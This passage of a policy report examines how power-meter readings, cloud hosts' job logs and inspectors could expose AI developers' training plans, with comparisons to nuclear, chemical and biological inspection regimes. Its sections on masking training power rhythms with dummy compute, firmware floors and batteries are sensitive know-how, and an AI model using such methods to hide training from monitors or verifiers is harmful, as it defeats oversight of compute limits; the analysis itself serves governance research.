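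Southern Company, which owns utilities in the southeastern United States, now caps a data center's power fluctuations at 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 hertz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 hertz (Cheerla 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*). The caps apply where the site connects to the grid, separately for each 0.1-hertz band. Fuller (2026) explains in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* that the cap on the lower range protects the grid from oscillations within and between regions, while the cap on the upper range protects turbine shafts.

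A utility needs better measurements to check these limits than to time training steps. It has to analyze at least ten seconds of readings at a time to separate frequencies 0.1 hertz apart, and it needs more than 110 readings a second to measure a 55-hertz swing. Chatterjee and colleagues found that phasor sensors can understate fast swings, and they recommend adding instruments that record the electrical waveform. A utility that enforces the limits will therefore collect more than enough detail to time any training steps that remain visible.

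The limits don't require a site to eliminate regular swings in its power use. Dominion's 10–15 MW swings might comply with Southern Company's rule, depending on whether the utility measures a swing from its midpoint or from peak to trough. Some smoothing methods hide training better than others.

Software can run pointless calculations on the chips during each pause. Choukse and colleagues built a system called Firefly that does this. It could keep power as high as the chip's rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Firefly wastes energy, and the host and customer must work closely together to run it.

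Firmware on NVIDIA's GB200 chips lets the host or the developer set a minimum power level and limit how fast power changes. The highest minimum available is 90% of rated power, which increased energy use by 10.5% in a simulation based on the production trace. Chips can also briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, so power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated level. For a 100 MW job, that could mean a swing of 20 MW, more than the swings Dominion recorded.

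**Batteries.** A battery can charge during each pause and discharge while the chips calculate, which smooths the power draw without giving the chips pointless work. Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider puts a battery beside each rack and adds a filter of capacitors and inductors to smooth changes lasting less than about 50 milliseconds. In a test, when the rack's power use suddenly dropped by 80%, its draw from the grid fell gradually over tens of seconds. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, but a modern AI rack can draw more than 100.

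EasyRider's control rule shows which changes it hides. If i_R is the current the rack uses and i_B the current charging the battery, the battery follows

di_B/dt + β × i_B + di_R/dt = 0,

where β is the fastest change that the grid operator allows, as a fraction of the rack's full power per second. The grid supplies both currents, i_G = i_R + i_B, so

di_G/dt = −β × (i_G − i_R).

The current from the grid therefore moves toward what the rack is using, and moves more slowly as the gap closes. For a smooth swing that repeats every T seconds, the share that reaches the grid is 1/√(1 + (2π/βT)²). If β is 10% per second, the shares are:

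| Time for one rise and fall | Share of the swing that reaches the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2% |
| 2.5 seconds | 4% |
| 5 seconds | 8% |
| 22 seconds | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

With this setting, a 15 MW swing every 2.5 seconds would shrink to about 0.6 MW. An observer might still be able to measure that by averaging over hundreds of thousands of steps. No published test has tried to detect training behind such batteries, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that suppresses a narrow range of frequencies. Removing half the signal near the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points, while removing 90–100% of it at 1.0–1.2 hertz cut detection to 45–63%. A utility may therefore be satisfied with modest smoothing and still be able to detect training.

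How well smoothing works also depends on where the observer measures. Batteries beside the racks hide the rhythm from a meter at the site's grid connection, but not from one between the batteries and the chips. An inspector could negotiate for a meter there. The host operator wouldn't need one, because its telemetry comes from the chips.

### Slow changes remain visible

None of these methods hides the start or end of a long job. Choukse and colleagues say that storing enough energy to cover a job's start-up and shutdown would be expensive, take up a lot of rack space, and might not be worthwhile because these events are rare. Firmware only makes the change more gradual. Grid operators' limits on slower changes are also too loose to hide either event. *Large Load Performance Requirements* (Rashwan and Meridji, 2026) lists a maximum of 60 MW per minute for the Danish operator Energinet, which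 would allow a site to shed 28 MW in half a minute.

An ordinary billing meter can record such a change. In the invented job log, 16,384 chips stopped on September 20, and most of them resumed work on smaller jobs on September 22. At a site of about 100 MW, the meter would show a drop of nearly 10 MW for about two days, unless another customer took over the chips. At a gigawatt site, ordinary changes in cooling and other jobs could easily hide the drop.

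Total power can also suggest when a developer moves from training to serving customers, because inference load rises and falls with users' daily activity. A rival with hourly readings might notice this change around the time of a launch, but couldn't tell which model was running.

A competitor would first need to get the meter readings, and none of these studies describes a competitor doing that. Utilities and grid operators hold most of the readings, but some become public. Mishra and colleagues published a chart of the rhythms in their data center's power use over the year, replacing the substation's name with a letter. A rival who recognized the site from its size, region and start date could tell from the chart roughly when its workload changed.

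## Host operators that see their competitors' records

A host operator that builds its own models already has records of its customers' jobs that are far more detailed than an electricity company's readings. Several leading AI developers rent chips from such operators.

### Which developers rent from rivals

Anthropic rents computing power from at least four companies that develop competing models. The terms below come from Fortune (2026), *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (in the newsletter capefearadvisors), AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the software blogger Willison (2026), who quotes SpaceX's share prospectus.

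| Host | Its own models | Disclosed deal with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google | Gemini | Up to a million Google chips, drawing more than a gigawatt |
| Microsoft | MAI | $30 billion |
| SpaceX | Grok | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 |

Anthropic filed its own prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

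The SpaceX deal puts two rivals in the closest contact, because SpaceX owns xAI, the laboratory behind Grok, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. SpaceX expects to sign more contracts of this kind. In May 2026 xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents chips. But The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic mainly uses the capacity to run finished models for its subscribers. SpaceX would therefore learn more about demand for Claude than about how Anthropic trains it. Amazon is better placed to observe training, since Anthropic has called Amazon its primary training partner.

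Microsoft has long been OpenAI's main host, and it held about 27% of the company after a reorganization in October 2025. OpenAI agreed at the time to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon. Google trains Gemini in its own data centers, so it can hold a competitor's records without exposing its own.

Hosts also publish some of this information. Capefearadvisors notes that Google's and Amazon's filings include Anthropic's two largest deals only in bigger totals, while the smaller SpaceX deal is listed by name with its price. Anyone can therefore look up Anthropic's monthly bill from SpaceX, but only SpaceX can see what the chips are doing.

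### What the US competition regulator found

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published a report on these partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a year later.

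The FTC staff found that the hosts obtained ownership stakes, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exert control. Developers had to spend much of the money they received from a host on that host's cloud. One of the staff's three competition concerns was that a partnership may give the host sensitive technical and business information that other companies can't get.

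That concern covers much more than job logs. A host that invests in a developer may receive its financial reports, and engineers who help the developer adapt its software to the host's chips learn something about the software. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI went further, giving Microsoft access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Job logs would add little to that, except perhaps advance notice of work OpenAI hadn't yet handed over.

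The FTC report is good evidence that hosts have privileged access. It describes the competitive harm as a possibility and includes no allegation that a host has used a developer's information against that developer.

### What the contracts promise

Standard cloud terms protect a customer's content much more strictly than the records of its usage. Under Amazon's 2025 customer agreement, the company could not look at or use content except to provide the service or obey the law. Usage statistics were classed separately as "service attributes", which Amazon could process for billing, administration, support and fraud investigations. The clause on service attributes mostly concerned where Amazon would process them.

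Microsoft's standard data protection terms were more explicit, letting the company compile statistics from usage logs for internal purposes that included forecasting, capacity planning and "product strategy". Microsoft could do this only in connection with providing its services, and without examining customers' content. Even so, a decision about how large to make its next model could arguably count as product strategy.

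Technical barriers to staff access have the same gap. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its employees can't log in and read a customer's memory. Google offers customers a log of each time its staff opened their data. Both measures cover customers' content, but a manager planning next year's capacity can see how many chips each customer uses without opening any of that content.

Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to negotiate stricter terms and may well have. The companies keep most of those terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who build a host's own models can see usage by named customers. They also don't know how long hosts keep job records, or whether a developer can audit who has opened them.

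### How a host could profit from the records

To time a launch, a host would need the most detailed records, the job log and the inference load. Together, these narrowed the release window to 18 days in the earlier worked forecast. With that much warning, a host could bring forward its own model or prepare a price cut for the same week.

A host that sees only part of a developer's work could easily get a launch date wrong. Anthropic's capacity under the SpaceX contract grew during May and June 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. If SpaceX saw the load rise in those weeks, the cause might have been the coming launch or the availability of more chips.

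A host can gain an advantage in contract talks from just the bill and the share of rented chips in use. A customer whose chips are busy day and night can't easily leave, while one with a third of them idle will probably ask for fewer. At the SpaceX deal's $1.25 billion a month, a 1% change in price is worth $150 million a year. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so the price could come up for discussion at almost any time. This use of the records is also the hardest to prohibit, because every supplier knows how much its customers buy and a host needs usage data to plan its capacity.

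A host could also use the same bills to guide its investments. It sees which young AI companies are increasing their spending fastest, often before they publish any revenue figures. The potential gain is large. Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, starting in 2023, and Fortune reports that the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. Nothing public suggests that Amazon based the investment on usage records, and any investor can ask a company for such figures before buying a stake. But a host already knows which companies to ask, and it can check their answers against its own records.

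A host needs several months of records to copy a customer's decision to scale up. Suppose a customer runs many small experiments and then commits 16,384 chips to one job. The host could reasonably infer that the experiments had gone well, and might make a similar investment without paying for the experiments. It wouldn't know which technique had worked, but knowing where the customer is shifting its spending can still be valuable. During the ten months when OpenAI kept o1 secret, for example, a host that noticed a customer moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning could have started investigating the approach before the public knew about it.

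Trading needs the least information, since a trader can profit from a bet on a release date without knowing anything else about the model. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on which company will release a model and when. A trader could also buy or sell shares in a listed developer, its competitors or its chip suppliers. The profits would probably go to an individual employee breaking company policy, whereas the other uses would benefit the host.

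### Staff who traded on confidential information

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose which bets the employee had made. Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had identified suspicious trades on OpenAI's products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome. This suggests that people who knew the launch date traded on it, but it doesn't prove who they were or how they knew.

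Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, reports that US authorities criminally charged a Google employee with insider trading. The bets involved Google's search data, not the release of a model.

Host operators resemble auditors, who also see their clients' secrets because clients pay them for a service. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges for betting on companies whose accounts the firm checks (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). KPMG had a strong reason to prevent such bets, since its business depends on clients' trust, but a firm's incentive evidently doesn't always deter an individual employee.

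US law already covers much of this. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fall under the federal commodities law. The commission's rules against fraud forbid trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. A data center employee who bet on a customer's launch after reading the customer's job log would probably break those rules. Detecting the trade would be harder, particularly on a market that doesn't verify its users' identities.

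In these cases, staff at technology companies and professional firms were accused of trading on secrets, sometimes for large sums. None of the cases involves a host's employee trading on a customer's training records.

### The Amazon marketplace case

The nearest precedent for a company misusing its customers' records is Amazon's online marketplace, where Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2019 and in November 2020 reached the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using non-public data about those sellers, including their orders, revenue and visitor numbers. The Commission said the data fed into automated systems that helped Amazon decide what to sell and at what price.

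In April 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had looked at detailed sales figures for a car-trunk organizer made by a small company called Fortem, and that Amazon later introduced a similar product. Amazon's policy barred staff from using an individual seller's data to develop its own products, but it treated figures covering two or more sellers as aggregated. Fortem accounted for nearly all the sales in the figures the employees saw. Amazon said its policies forbade the reported conduct, and it began an internal investigation.

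The European case ended in December 2022 without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated systems would use non-public data about independent sellers in its competing retail business. The promise lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors it. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue without having to prove the original case.

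A host that trains its own models has a conflict of interest similar to Amazon's, and its records can be just as useful. But Amazon's marketplace had a huge number of small sellers, who had little bargaining power and whose data was easy to feed into a pricing system. A host might have only two or three customers training frontier models. A few people could use those customers' records just by reading a log, which would be easier to hide but also easier to prevent by restricting access.

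The EU has since turned the principle into a general rule. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest online platforms from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

### Why a host might leave the records alone

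The main argument against expecting a host to misuse competitors' records is that it has more to lose than to gain. SpaceX receives about $15 billion a year from Anthropic, which could leave on three months' notice. Other AI developers would also hear about any scandal. For a host with many customers, timing a launch slightly better is unlikely to be worth that risk.

Some hosts have another reason for restraint because they own part of the competitor. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which Fortune put at $74 billion, was about a fifth of the $380 billion valuation used for that estimate. Harming Anthropic's business would reduce the value of the stake, but this protects Anthropic only partially, since Amazon would bear about a fifth of the loss and keep all the benefit to its own models. An investor may also receive information that an ordinary supplier would not.

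Large developers can avoid depending on one host. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst saying that Anthropic deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Developers can also use cloud companies that don't sell frontier models of their own, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on custom data centers with the cloud company Fluidstack.

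Using several hosts keeps any one of them from seeing all of a developer's work, but more companies then see some of it. A large pretraining run needs thousands of closely connected chips, so one host may still see the whole run. Moving to another host can also take a long time. The same analyst distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. A developer that distrusts its host might have to stay for months or years.

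These incentives work best against misuse that customers would notice. A developer might recognize a secret technique that a host had copied, but a host that used the records to launch a model two weeks early or hold firm on a price could give ordinary reasons for doing so. The absence of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that hosts never look at the records, though it is not evidence that they do. There appears to be no public case of a host using a customer's training records to compete with that customer.

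### What governments can learn through hosts

A government can learn about foreign AI developers from the companies that host them. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, American providers must comply with valid legal demands for customer records, even those stored abroad. Such demands normally concern a specific investigation, but export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries, can require hosts to gather information about their customers routinely.

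In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training certain large models, along with the estimated computation and the expected start and end dates of the training runs. Commerce had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it.

A separate 2024 program offered approved foreign data centers easier access to chips. In return, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, a data center might have to admit US officials for inspections and might also have to limit the computing power it sold to certain countries.

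Until recently, export controls mostly did not apply to rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that its rules didn't cover cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could legally use one in another country over the internet.

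BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

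The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For chips like the H100, TPP is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. At its 8-bit peak, an H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The fictional job 48213 would exceed it more than 20 times over. A data center just under the threshold could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about five months.

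To apply the test, a host must know who its customers are, who ultimately owns them and how much computing power it provides to them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes rule text that requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. The host must also keep checking its customers, because a later change of customer can trigger the license requirement. If it links several data centers to work as one, their computing power counts together. None of this requires the host to examine job start times or telemetry.

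Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. A host relying on this exemption would presumably need evidence of what its customer's chips were doing. It could accept a signed statement or check the type of workload with the telemetry methods described earlier.

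The rule also produces records for the government. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, and an application would presumably identify those customers. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported, which Stan says must happen every month.

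An earlier rule, from January 2026, goes further in one respect, because it lets BIS learn which companies plan to rent chips before they run any jobs. The rule covers exports of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must submit the buyer's procedures for checking customers and the names of any intended remote users in China and several other countries.

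## How earlier inspection regimes protected commercial secrets

A government can learn from export licensing who rents advanced chips, but an inspector inside the data center would also see how companies use them. International inspectors have visited nuclear and chemical companies for decades. They would also have visited drug companies under a proposed treaty that collapsed in 2001, partly because the United States thought inspections would expose business secrets.

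### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors read a plant's records of its nuclear material, take their own measurements and compare the two. Most countries' agreements with the agency follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153.

Under the model text, the IAEA can ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It can't pass on what it learns, except to its own board and to staff who need the information for their work. A country that considers a plant's design especially sensitive can make inspectors study the drawings on its own premises instead of handing over a copy.

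Each country must also approve each inspector who works there. It can object to an inspector even after accepting them, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. A government that suspects an inspector of working for a rival can therefore keep that person out without proving the suspicion. A country could also use this right to obstruct inspections, so the IAEA's board can step in if it keeps refusing people. A company has no such right and would have to persuade its government to object.

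These rules didn't settle how much inspectors could see inside gas centrifuge plants. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and the know-how for building one is a commercial secret that could also help someone make a bomb. The same plant can make reactor fuel or, after changes to its pipes, weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors had good reason to want access.

Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) reports that disagreement over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach to safeguards for more than ten years. The project, named for its six participating countries, produced one in the early 1980s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which enriched uranium together, struggled even to agree on a joint position. By late 1981, the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for the plant at Almelo. An IAEA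 negotiator interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, recalls still working on the project in 1985.

The countries settled on limited access to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors do most of their measuring outside the halls and can enter only a limited number of times a year, at short notice, to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes. This works because inspectors can account for the uranium without knowing how to build a centrifuge.

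The best-known leak of centrifuge secrets came from inside the industry. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and Libya was still buying machines based on them in the early 2000s. There appears to be no public case of an IAEA inspector passing a centrifuge design to a competitor.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical plants, because a plant that makes pesticides or plastics may also be able to make ingredients for weapons. It carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, averaging 11 inspector-days each (OPCW, 2025). Depending on the arrangements for each plant, inspectors may tour agreed areas, read records, analyze samples and use monitoring equipment.

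While the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being drafted, companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes and production methods. *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) compared the draft with earlier arms control agreements.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars inspectors from recording anything they happen to see that has no bearing on chemical weapons. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up at that plant. Where possible, OPCW, which carries out the inspections, must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential information.

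Strict rules for inspectors cover only some of the people who could leak a company's secrets, because other governments also receive a lot of information. The annex requires OPCW to routinely give member countries one another's declarations, including those about the chemical industry. All 193 members must protect this information according to its classification. OPCW reports that member countries' errors in handling confidential information fell from 25 to 10 in 2024.

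#### Managed access

The convention also allows a challenge inspection, in which one member accuses another of cheating and asks OPCW to search a particular site. The inspectors and the host country then negotiate what the inspectors can see, an arrangement called managed access. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
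- cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled substances are present;
- let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of searching all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't breaking the treaty. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host must also let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so it can't use managed access to delay them indefinitely.

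No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so although managed access is well designed in theory, nobody had used it in the kind of inspection it was mainly meant for.

#### When an inspector breaks the rules

OPCW's director must open an investigation when there is good reason to suspect a leak or when any member country alleges one. Under OPCW (2017), the investigation must consider how much damage the leak caused and whether anyone gained a competitive advantage. The director can discipline current employees. For former employees, the penalties are a written reprimand, a ban on working for OPCW again and the loss of financial benefits. The director can also lift an employee's legal immunity after a serious breach that caused damage, so that a national court can hear the case.

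These penalties might deter someone who wants to keep working as an inspector, but a competitor could easily offer more than the benefits the inspector would lose. A company whose secret leaks has little recourse against the OPCW, because the annex exempts the organization from liability for breaches by its staff.

The best-documented leak involved OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, not business secrets. In May 2019 a website published an unofficial assessment of two gas cylinders from the town. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blamed two former inspectors for breaches connected with the Douma case. One had given university professors a USB drive containing files from OPCW's highest secrecy class. The other had kept discussing confidential information with staff after leaving in August 2018.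 Both refused to cooperate, and the breach investigators couldn't establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

The report mentions no payment to either inspector, and the second openly challenged the OPCW's conclusions about Douma. Both had worked at the OPCW for more than ten years and had signed secrecy agreements. The OPCW's rules helped it identify a breach afterwards but didn't stop an experienced employee from copying files onto a USB drive.

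A separate commission handles confidentiality disputes between OPCW and its member states. It was set up in 1997 and had never had a case as of 2016 (OPCW, 2016). In May 2024 the commissioners were practicing on an invented case to be ready "if called upon", according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The lack of disputes is only mildly reassuring, because a chemical company that lost a secret might never discover that an inspector was the source, and its government might prefer to complain privately.

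### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains no measures for checking compliance. From 1995 its members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories.

Britain and several other countries held trial inspections in the 1990s, some of them at commercial sites. The British trials suggested that managed access could protect business secrets while still giving inspectors useful information. PhRMA, the trade association for large US drug companies, still opposed routine visits and favored inspections only in response to a specific suspicion. The trials couldn't fully address its concern about theft, because inspectors in a friendly exercise have little reason to steal secrets.

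The United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol on July 25, 2001. Its negotiator said that a biological plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit, and that the arrangement of ordinary equipment could show how the company had made production more efficient (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). Even if a company used all the draft's protections, it couldn't be sure what inspectors would infer from what they were allowed to see.

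Mahley also thought the protections themselves could harm companies. A company that covered its equipment might look as if it were hiding something, and a competitor could exploit this by making a false accusation. The company would then have to reveal secrets to clear its name, and it might already have lost business by that point.

Other delegations were less concerned. Mahley quoted one that wanted to delete the references to commercial information on the grounds that only a few advanced countries cared about it. Two weeks earlier, former US ambassador James Leonard had argued at a congressional hearing that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer. Mahley also addressed that hearing (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims 2001) called the American decision a huge mistake.

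The talks collapsed after the US rejected the protocol, as Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports. Concern about business secrets was only one reason the protocol failed. Mahley's main objection was that inspections wouldn't catch cheats, since thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant. He also worried about exposing defenses against biological weapons. A government may accept some commercial risk for an effective treaty, but Mahley saw no security benefit to offset that risk.

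Because the protocol never took effect, it has no record of leaks.

### How an inspector could pass on an advantage

A government could lend an inspectorate one of its intelligence officers, or an engineer who plans to return to one of the country's companies. In the 1990s the UN commission that disarmed Iraq relied heavily on staff loaned by governments. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government could also use this method to help its companies.

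The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by letting members review inspectors in advance. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, members receive each inspector's name, nationality and professional background and have 30 days to accept or reject them. For challenge inspections, the OPCW can't choose inspectors from the accusing or accused country. But the accusing country can name an observer, and nationality is a poor guide to an inspector's loyalties when companies recruit worldwide.

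An inspector could also take a job in the industry later. The OPCW's secrecy agreements forbid former staff to reveal what they learned, but don't stop them from working for a chemical company. A former inspector could steer a new employer away from a method that had failed elsewhere without copying a document or saying where the advice came from, so a breach would be very difficult to prove.

An inspector who visits many sites can learn things that no single company knows. Inspection notes on one AI developer might show that it had moved half its chips to reinforcement learning, and notes on five could show whether the whole industry was doing the same. The OPCW limits this risk by giving its staff only the information they need, but an inspector can still compare plants from memory.

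Finally, a thief could bypass the inspectors and break into the inspectorate's database. OPCW reports frequent phishing and malware attacks in 2024, including sophisticated ones aimed at particular employees. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes Russian agents who tried to hack into OPCW's wireless network. Russia also secretly obtained a confidential report from a Swiss laboratory that worked for OPCW, and its foreign minister quoted the report at a news conference. A database of AI training records would be at least as attractive to a government with its own AI industry.

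### How well the comparison fits AI

The earlier regimes work best when the inspector and the company care about different facts. A chemical company can hide a recipe and still show that no nerve agent is present. Protecting a secret is much harder when the inspector has to measure it.

| Inspection | What the inspector needs to establish | What the company wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant | Where the uranium goes and how enriched it is | How the centrifuges work |
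| Chemical plant | Whether banned production is taking place | Recipes and production methods |
| Biological plant, under the failed protocol | What the plant could make and in what quantities | Capacity and layout |
| Data center, under a training limit | How much computation each training run used | How much computation each training run used, and when |

A limit on training computation therefore resembles the biological protocol more than the two treaties that work. A ban on all training would be closer to the chemical case, because the inspector would only need to know whether any training was taking place. Under a limit, the inspector may still need only a yes or no answer for each run, but a person or system that both sides trust must examine the detailed records to check that answer.

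Large data centers are easier to find than biological laboratories, which removes one of Mahley's main objections. This advantage would shrink if developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

Training records are also easier to carry away than a plant design. Someone can copy months of logs in seconds and easily combine them with logs from other companies. Keeping the logs on site, as the OPCW does with some plans, would prevent copying, but an inspector could still remember key facts, which are easier for most people to memorize than a centrifuge design. In the invented log described earlier, 16,384 H100s ran from June 29 to September 20. An inspector who remembered only those facts could later calculate that the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40% utilization and no long breaks.

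The OPCW's practice of storing records without identifying the plant would also protect AI companies less than it protects chemical companies. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024, so a record with the plant's name removed may match many of them. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models. If a record showed 100,000 chips in use since March, a well-informed reader could probably guess which company it described.

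More frequent inspections also reveal more. An OPCW team that visits a chemical plant for a few days sees a small part of the year's work. Continuous monitoring of a data center would show each change of plan as it happened, while the information was still useful to a rival.

Training records lose value faster than plant designs. Khan's designs were still useful to buyers about 30 years later, but a predicted release date is worthless after the release. Technical methods stay valuable longer, though not for decades. At the rate RAND reported, better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 180 in five years. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreements would therefore outlast the value of most of what an AI inspector learned. Even a one-year ban on inspectors joining an AI company would make their knowledge of launch dates nearly useless to a new employer.

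Punishing leaks would do less good than preventing them. The OPCW published the findings of its investigation into the Douma leak about nine months after the assessment appeared online. A competitor that learned a launch date from an inspector would have finished using it long before a similar investigation ended. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to prevent leaks, for instance by keeping records sealed until they had lost their commercial value.

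### What AI proposals and companies offer

The AI verification proposals described earlier acknowledge that inspectors could expose business secrets, but not all of them would protect companies from the inspectors. Dean and Larsen's plan to publish only totals, for example, would hide a company's secrets from the public more than from its auditor.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. It assumes that inspections may have to cover work involving personal, corporate and state secrets. Its solution relies on special-purpose hardware in data centers and on a separate data center, checked by both sides, that would run calculations on sensitive information without revealing it. In principle, inspectors could learn whether a training run had exceeded a limit without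 seeing its start date or number of chips.

This would protect secrets better than managed access. A human inspector might notice something beside a covered machine, whereas a well-designed calculation would release only the agreed answer. But both sides would have to trust the hardware and software, and a flaw could expose everyone's records at once. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely more on the kinds of rules that the OPCW and the IAEA use for people.

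AI companies have begun to say they would let outsiders in, mainly to examine safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours. Both said they were willing to meet Amodei and representatives of other leading developers.

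Anthropic would invite the evaluators, so it could presumably turn away anyone with ties to a competitor. It would have less choice with a government inspectorate. The evaluators could also publish their main findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control, whereas the OPCW can publish only general information unless the country concerned agrees to release more. The evaluators' right to publish would make it harder for Anthropic to hide a safety problem, but competitors could also learn that a new model exists from a report on its risks.

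Supporting this plan is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspectors from a foreign government or an international agency. Companies could also back out of a voluntary arrangement. Ough notes that in 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling highly capable AI, then dissolved it within a year.

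## Limiting leakage by aggregating records or adding noise

An inspector checking compliance with a limit on training computation needs detailed records, but the public and rival companies don't. The inspector could keep the records private and publish only totals or averages (aggregation), or add random errors to the figures before publishing them. Both methods are standard for census and business statistics, but they are harder to apply to frontier AI because so few companies contribute to the figures.

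### What different totals hide

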